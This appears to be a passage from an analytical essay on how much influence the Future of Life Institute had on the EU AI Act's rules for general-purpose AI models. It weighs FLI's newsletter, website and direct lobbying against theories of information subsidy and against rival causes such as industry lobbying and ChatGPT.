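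Uuk's roles as newsletter editor and FLI representative can be very close. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed him in mid-October as FLI's head of European policy. Asked about the state of the debate, Uuk mentioned Virkkunen's work on international agreements and Voss's complaint about enforcement, the two stories that had opened his 6 October newsletter. He described both fairly, but he chooses which stories thousands of professionals see and also uses those stories when he speaks for FLI. Even in good faith, someone who spends his working week on the risks of advanced AI will naturally find news about those risks more important than news about, say, medical-device standards.

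FLI is, however, open about being the publisher. Its name is in the welcome line of all seven issues counted, and its EU lobby register number is in the description of the audio edition. The seven issues contain four items on FLI's own work: guides to whistleblowing, GPAI enforcement and transparency duties, and the new Explorer. Uuk names FLI in each item, and none contains an argument for a policy.

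The labels are incomplete, though. In issue #84 Uuk wrote that the whistleblowing guide was on "the AI Act website", which a newcomer could take for an official site. The welcome line does not mention that FLI lobbies on the Act, and one more clause would fix that. Uuk's list of recommended newsletters includes one by Mark Brakel, his colleague at FLI. The blurb describes it as "unaffiliated with any of the major AI companies" but does not mention FLI. The list also includes a newsletter by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a well-known sceptic about claims of existential risk from AI.

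Readers can check the summaries against their sources, and some do. Under issue #77, a reader from Spain pointed out that the country had named 12 authorities to protect fundamental rights, not 22, and linked to a government document. The reader blamed the Euronews report that Uuk had summarised. Checking is harder when the source is behind a paywall. Both POLITICO stories that opened issue #112 link to the outlet's subscription service for professionals, so many subscribers could read only Uuk's paragraph. Links also don't show which stories Uuk left out, so a reader would have to follow the same fortnight's news elsewhere to judge the selection.

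## Whether being a trusted source gave FLI influence over the law

The news and guides FLI chooses to publish can affect policy only if the right people rely on them. FLI reports that its EU AI Act newsletter had 47,000 subscribers in September 2025 and more than 50,000 in 2026. It also reports that the website has more than 150,000 users a month and more than 60,000 a week. If both figures cover the same period, the average user visits in nearly two different weeks of each month, so many people probably use the site for ongoing work rather than to answer a single question. FLI's general newsletter, which has a separate list, had 41,000 subscribers when it published the issue *Save the EU AI Act* in November 2023.

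All these counts come from FLI, and none shows how many readers are officials. FLI still calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" in the footer of an early post by Uuk. Independent signs of use include the University of Amsterdam's link to the site and the Spanish reader's correction to the newsletter. The best sign of standing with officials is the podcast interview with Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office. But an official may give an interview to reach the audience without relying on the publication herself.

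### How free information could become influence

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy set out the idea of an information subsidy in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982). Information takes time and money to find, so officials and journalists use more of it when an interest group gathers it and gives it away. Gandy thought the subsidy worked best when users could not see the interest behind it, for instance because it reached them as news. On this account, FLI's priorities and phrases should appear in the work of people who use its site. The account fails if those people take only the official wording of the law, which is the same everywhere.

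In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them do more for a shared cause. Legislators don't have time to work on every issue they care about. A lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and draft text lets an ally get more done with the same effort, without changing the ally's preferences. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time on allies, which makes little sense if they are trying to change minds or buy votes. On this account, FLI's most useful work would be its help to lawmakers who already wanted rules for GPAI models. A free public website fits the account badly, because Google's lobbyists can use it too. Evidence that FLI had converted its opponents would also count against the account.

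Pieter Bouwen argued in *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002) that EU institutions give access to groups that bring them information they need and cannot easily produce themselves. He distinguished expert knowledge, which he expected the Commission to want most, from information about the needs of Europe as a whole or of a particular country. Bouwen wrote about companies, but his theory extends easily to a non-profit with technical staff. Under this theory, FLI would get hearings and meetings in return for its knowledge of GPAI models, which few people in Brussels had at the time. The theory would explain little if equally expert groups were turned away, or if groups without expertise got in just as easily. Bouwen also warned that access is not the same as influence.

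### FLI's requests on GPAI models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so developers of models without a specific use escaped several of its requirements, as the Mozilla Foundation later pointed out. FLI objected from the start, publishing its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. A reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, lists the paper's main requests. FLI wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuse, and wanted the law to count harm to society even where harm to each individual is negligible. It also asked for whistleblower protection, a right for affected people to take legal action, and more ambitious regulatory sandboxes.

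The Council's first compromise text, from the Slovenian presidency, mentioned general-purpose AI but excluded most of it. In March 2022, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told a European Parliament hearing that these systems should have to meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). Two months later France, which then held the presidency, proposed almost the same requirement and added a duty to manage risks. FLI reported this under the headline "France backs major FLI position" (Jones (2022), in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*). Just before the proposal, FLI had held a workshop where Uuk explained to parliamentary assistants what such systems were and how the Act could regulate them.

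FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also supplied draft legal text for a definition and three new articles, each with a justification that a lawmaker could reuse. Uuk, the paper's contact, argued in it that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that European firms building on American models could not find or fix such flaws themselves.

In October 2022, FLI and nine other groups sent Parliament a joint letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They asked that GPAI providers meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, while the firms using the models handle matters specific to each use, such as human oversight.

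By July 2023 Parliament and the Council both had positions, and FLI wrote recommendations for the final negotiations. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked for outside assessments of general-purpose AI systems before sale and for "know-your-customer" checks, which would require providers to find out what their business customers were doing with a model and cut off dangerous uses. They also wanted negotiators to delete a clause in the Council's text that let providers escape their duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions.

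That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, and relying on codes of conduct instead. FLI responded with a public campaign. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that companies can ignore voluntary codes, citing X's exit from the EU's code on disinformation. It also argued that application developers cannot fix choices that a model's maker has already built in. FLI joined an open letter hosted by Avaaz that also called for binding rules.

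### What the adopted law contains

| FLI's request | Result in the 2024 Act |
|---|---|
| Cover GPAI in the Act itself, not in later implementing acts | Yes, in a separate chapter |
| Apply the high-risk requirements to all GPAI providers | No. All must meet lighter duties, such as documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risk have further ones |
| Outside assessment before a model goes on sale | No. Providers of the most capable models must test them but may do so themselves |
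| Know-your-customer checks | No |
| No escape by excluding high-risk uses | Mostly. GPAI duties apply whatever the use, but a similar exclusion still limits what some providers must hand over to other firms |
| Count harm to society as a whole | Yes, in the definition of systemic risk |
| A new, independent EU agency | Partly. The AI Office is part of the Commission |

FLI got general-purpose AI (GPAI) into the Act but failed to get most of its strictest demands. FLI's Brakel and Uuk had opposed separate classes of GPAI with different burdens, because companies might change how they sold their models to avoid the heavier burden. The Act has two classes, but it separates them by capability instead of business model, which avoids much of that problem.

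FLI pushed again for outside testing in the code of practice for GPAI models, with partial success. The final code of July 2025 commits signatories to using independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had obtained a much weaker code than was possible.

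### How much of this was FLI's doing?

The main outside account came from POLITICO, which reported in November 2022 that FLI had become influential on some of the most disputed parts of the Act and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the outlet that FLI was pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise. He thought it was sometimes a little too worried about technology but raised many good points.

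Zenner worked on the Act, so he was in a position to know, but his office also had ties to FLI. FLI's May 2022 paper credits Voss with proposing a version of its GPAI definition, and Zenner supplied FLI with material for the website. His praise is good evidence that FLI was useful to an office that shared part of its aim, as Hall and Deardorff would predict. It is weaker evidence that FLI changed anyone's mind. Voss agreed with FLI that the Act should cover systems like ChatGPT, but not on how strictly. When Parliament's lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to treat such systems as high-risk, he objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

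FLI's own evidence is its claim, in Uuk's staff profile, that he helped to shape these rules. The claim is modest and plausible, but FLI has an interest in making it and does not name a provision that would have been different without him.

One phrase is more specific evidence that FLI may have influenced the text. In October 2022, Uuk and four co-authors published a definition of general-purpose AI that included tasks for which a system "was not intentionally and specifically trained", and the joint letter used that definition. Parliament's position of June 2023 referred to applications for which a system "was not intentionally and specifically designed". The wording is similar enough to suggest borrowing, though both texts could have drawn on a common source. The Act's final definition of a GPAI model does not include the phrase, so even if FLI's wording reached Parliament, it was dropped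 during the negotiations.

The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation, but it accounts for only part of the outcome. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, six months after the French proposal. The Council adopted its position the following week, but governments had already largely settled the text. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain how general-purpose AI entered the draft, though it helps explain why the subject became so prominent in 2023 and why lawmakers focused on the models themselves. *Byte by byte*, a study by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how excitement over ChatGPT intensified a debate that Parliament had begun by the summer of 2022.

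Governments also had their own interests. FLI celebrated France's support in 2022. The French start-up Mistral AI then raised 105 million euros and became the country's hope for a European ChatGPT. By late 2023 France was leading the attempt to exempt foundation models, although it had heard FLI's arguments. Protecting a national company evidently mattered more to France than those arguments, which suggests that information is most effective when it does not conflict with a strong economic interest.

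FLI had allies with similar demands but different reasons. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla staff and others published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI, which more than 50 others signed. Sarah Myers West of AI Now told Tech Policy Press that discussions about the brief had started before ChatGPT's release. Other experts would therefore still have pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI without FLI, although most likely later, since FLI had been making the case since 2021.

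Technology companies pushed in the other direction and had far more access. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs registered in 2023, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording beside each institution's text. This is a legislative subsidy on a scale that FLI could hardly match, and it may explain why FLI had more success on whether to regulate GPAI than on how. The counts only partly support Bouwen. Expertise may have gained FLI access, but companies had expertise too, along with much larger lobbying budgets.

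FLI probably helped bring GPAI models into the Act early and keep them there. It was one of several causes, and there is no evidence that it was decisive.

### The part played by the website and newsletter

All the specific evidence of influence concerns direct lobbying, namely the hearing, the workshop, the draft articles and the letters. The newsletter began only in 2022, so it was at most a few months old when France made its proposal. FLI had its clearest success that year, and by the time the newsletter had more than 40,000 subscribers, FLI was defending rules that governments wanted to delay or cut. If a large readership were the source of FLI's influence, its results should have improved as the readership grew. This test is rough, because the politics had turned against regulation in the meantime and FLI might have lost more ground without its readers.

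FLI's reference work and lobbying overlapped in a few places. FLI put the May 2022 paper, a lobbying document, on the same website as the legal text, though its name was on every page of the paper. During the November 2023 campaign, FLI put a subscription link to the AI Act newsletter at the top of its list of campaign resources. FLI was using the campaign to find readers for the newsletter, which is not evidence that the newsletter helped it win the campaign.

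The third was a job leading FLI's work on enforcing the Act, which FLI advertised on its Compliance Checker page in November 2025. Under the fuller advertisement, *EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, the successful candidate would "support the capacity of the EU AI Office" and translate its output for audiences outside Brussels. That is close to Hall and Deardorff's subsidy, with an enforcement body in place of a legislator. It also suggests that the website offers FLI a better route to influence than persuasion. FLI could do explanatory work that a busy public office would otherwise have to do, and become a familiar partner in the process.

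A reputation for reliable reference work could also have helped FLI's lobbyists get meetings with officials. Zenner's contribution to the site shows that FLI's reference work and lobbying relationships overlapped in at least one case. But the lobbyists also had technical knowledge, money and well-known founders, and no official is on record as having met FLI because of the website. There is even less evidence for Gandy's account. The strongest candidate for borrowed wording, in the paper on drafting technical documentation, is a neutral summary of the risk levels rather than an FLI policy. The idea that the website or newsletter affected the law remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

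### Criticism of FLI's agenda and donors

POLITICO also reported a worry that FLI's fear of unlikely disasters would draw attention away from more immediate problems. Critics connect this fear to FLI's wealthy technology donors and its ties to the effective altruism movement, in which many people give great weight to risks to humanity's long-term future. Lawmakers have limited time, so the more they spend on hypothetical superintelligence, the less they have for systems that already hurt people. Corporate Europe Observatory gives the example of biased algorithms in the Netherlands and elsewhere that falsely accused thousands of people of benefit fraud.

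The dispute sharpened in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter ignored present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They attributed its priorities to longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate moral decisions. In April, however, a group of MEPs referred to the letter when they called for additional rules on very powerful AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

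FLI had already replied in the January 2022 forum thread, where Brakel and Uuk's team wrote that work on present and future risks "can go hand in hand". They added that people worried about bias should also worry about general-purpose systems, which could spread bias further. They noted that FLI had backed a statement on the Act that dealt with discrimination and fairness, by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups.

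The record on GPAI rules mostly supports this reply. EDRi, Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties all signed the October 2022 letter with FLI, and its examples were extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaks of personal data, not human extinction. Gebru helped lead the AI Now brief, which asked for much the same coverage a few weeks after she criticised FLI's pause letter. FLI may have chosen the examples partly because they were persuasive in Brussels, but the rule it wanted would have helped with both kinds of harm. The criticism is stronger when applied to the website's menu, which tilts toward GPAI.

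Industry groups made the opposite complaint, that such fears lead to rules that slow innovation. The software trade association BSA (2022) said in September 2022 that covering general-purpose AI would abandon the Act's risk-based approach, impose "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk systems and harm open-source development. BSA was criticizing the proposals in Parliament and the Council and did not name FLI. The following year, 150 European companies warned in an open letter of disproportionate compliance costs. FLI answered that Europe lags because it lacks investment, talent and computing power, and that small firms would pay more if the makers of models had no duties. This reply addresses who should bear the compliance costs better than it addresses how large they would be.

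FLI's American work has made a neutral image harder to maintain. In 2026 it held a gathering in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, opened a hub for AI litigation and filed a brief in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, according to its newsletter archive. It describes the AI Act website as "free, independent, and here to stay". The site is independent in the sense that FLI sells no compliance services and takes no money from large AI companies. But an OpenAI lawyer who consults it is using the work of an organisation that has filed a brief in a case against her employer. The newsletter's growth during 2026 shows no sign that readers left over this.

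Published criticism of the website itself is scarce. It consists mainly of corrections to particular errors and the warning about Buterin's money in the notes on AI ethics. Companies that fought the GPAI rules had a motive to attack the site as a lobby's tool, but no such attack is known. They may consider the site fair or too unimportant to attack.
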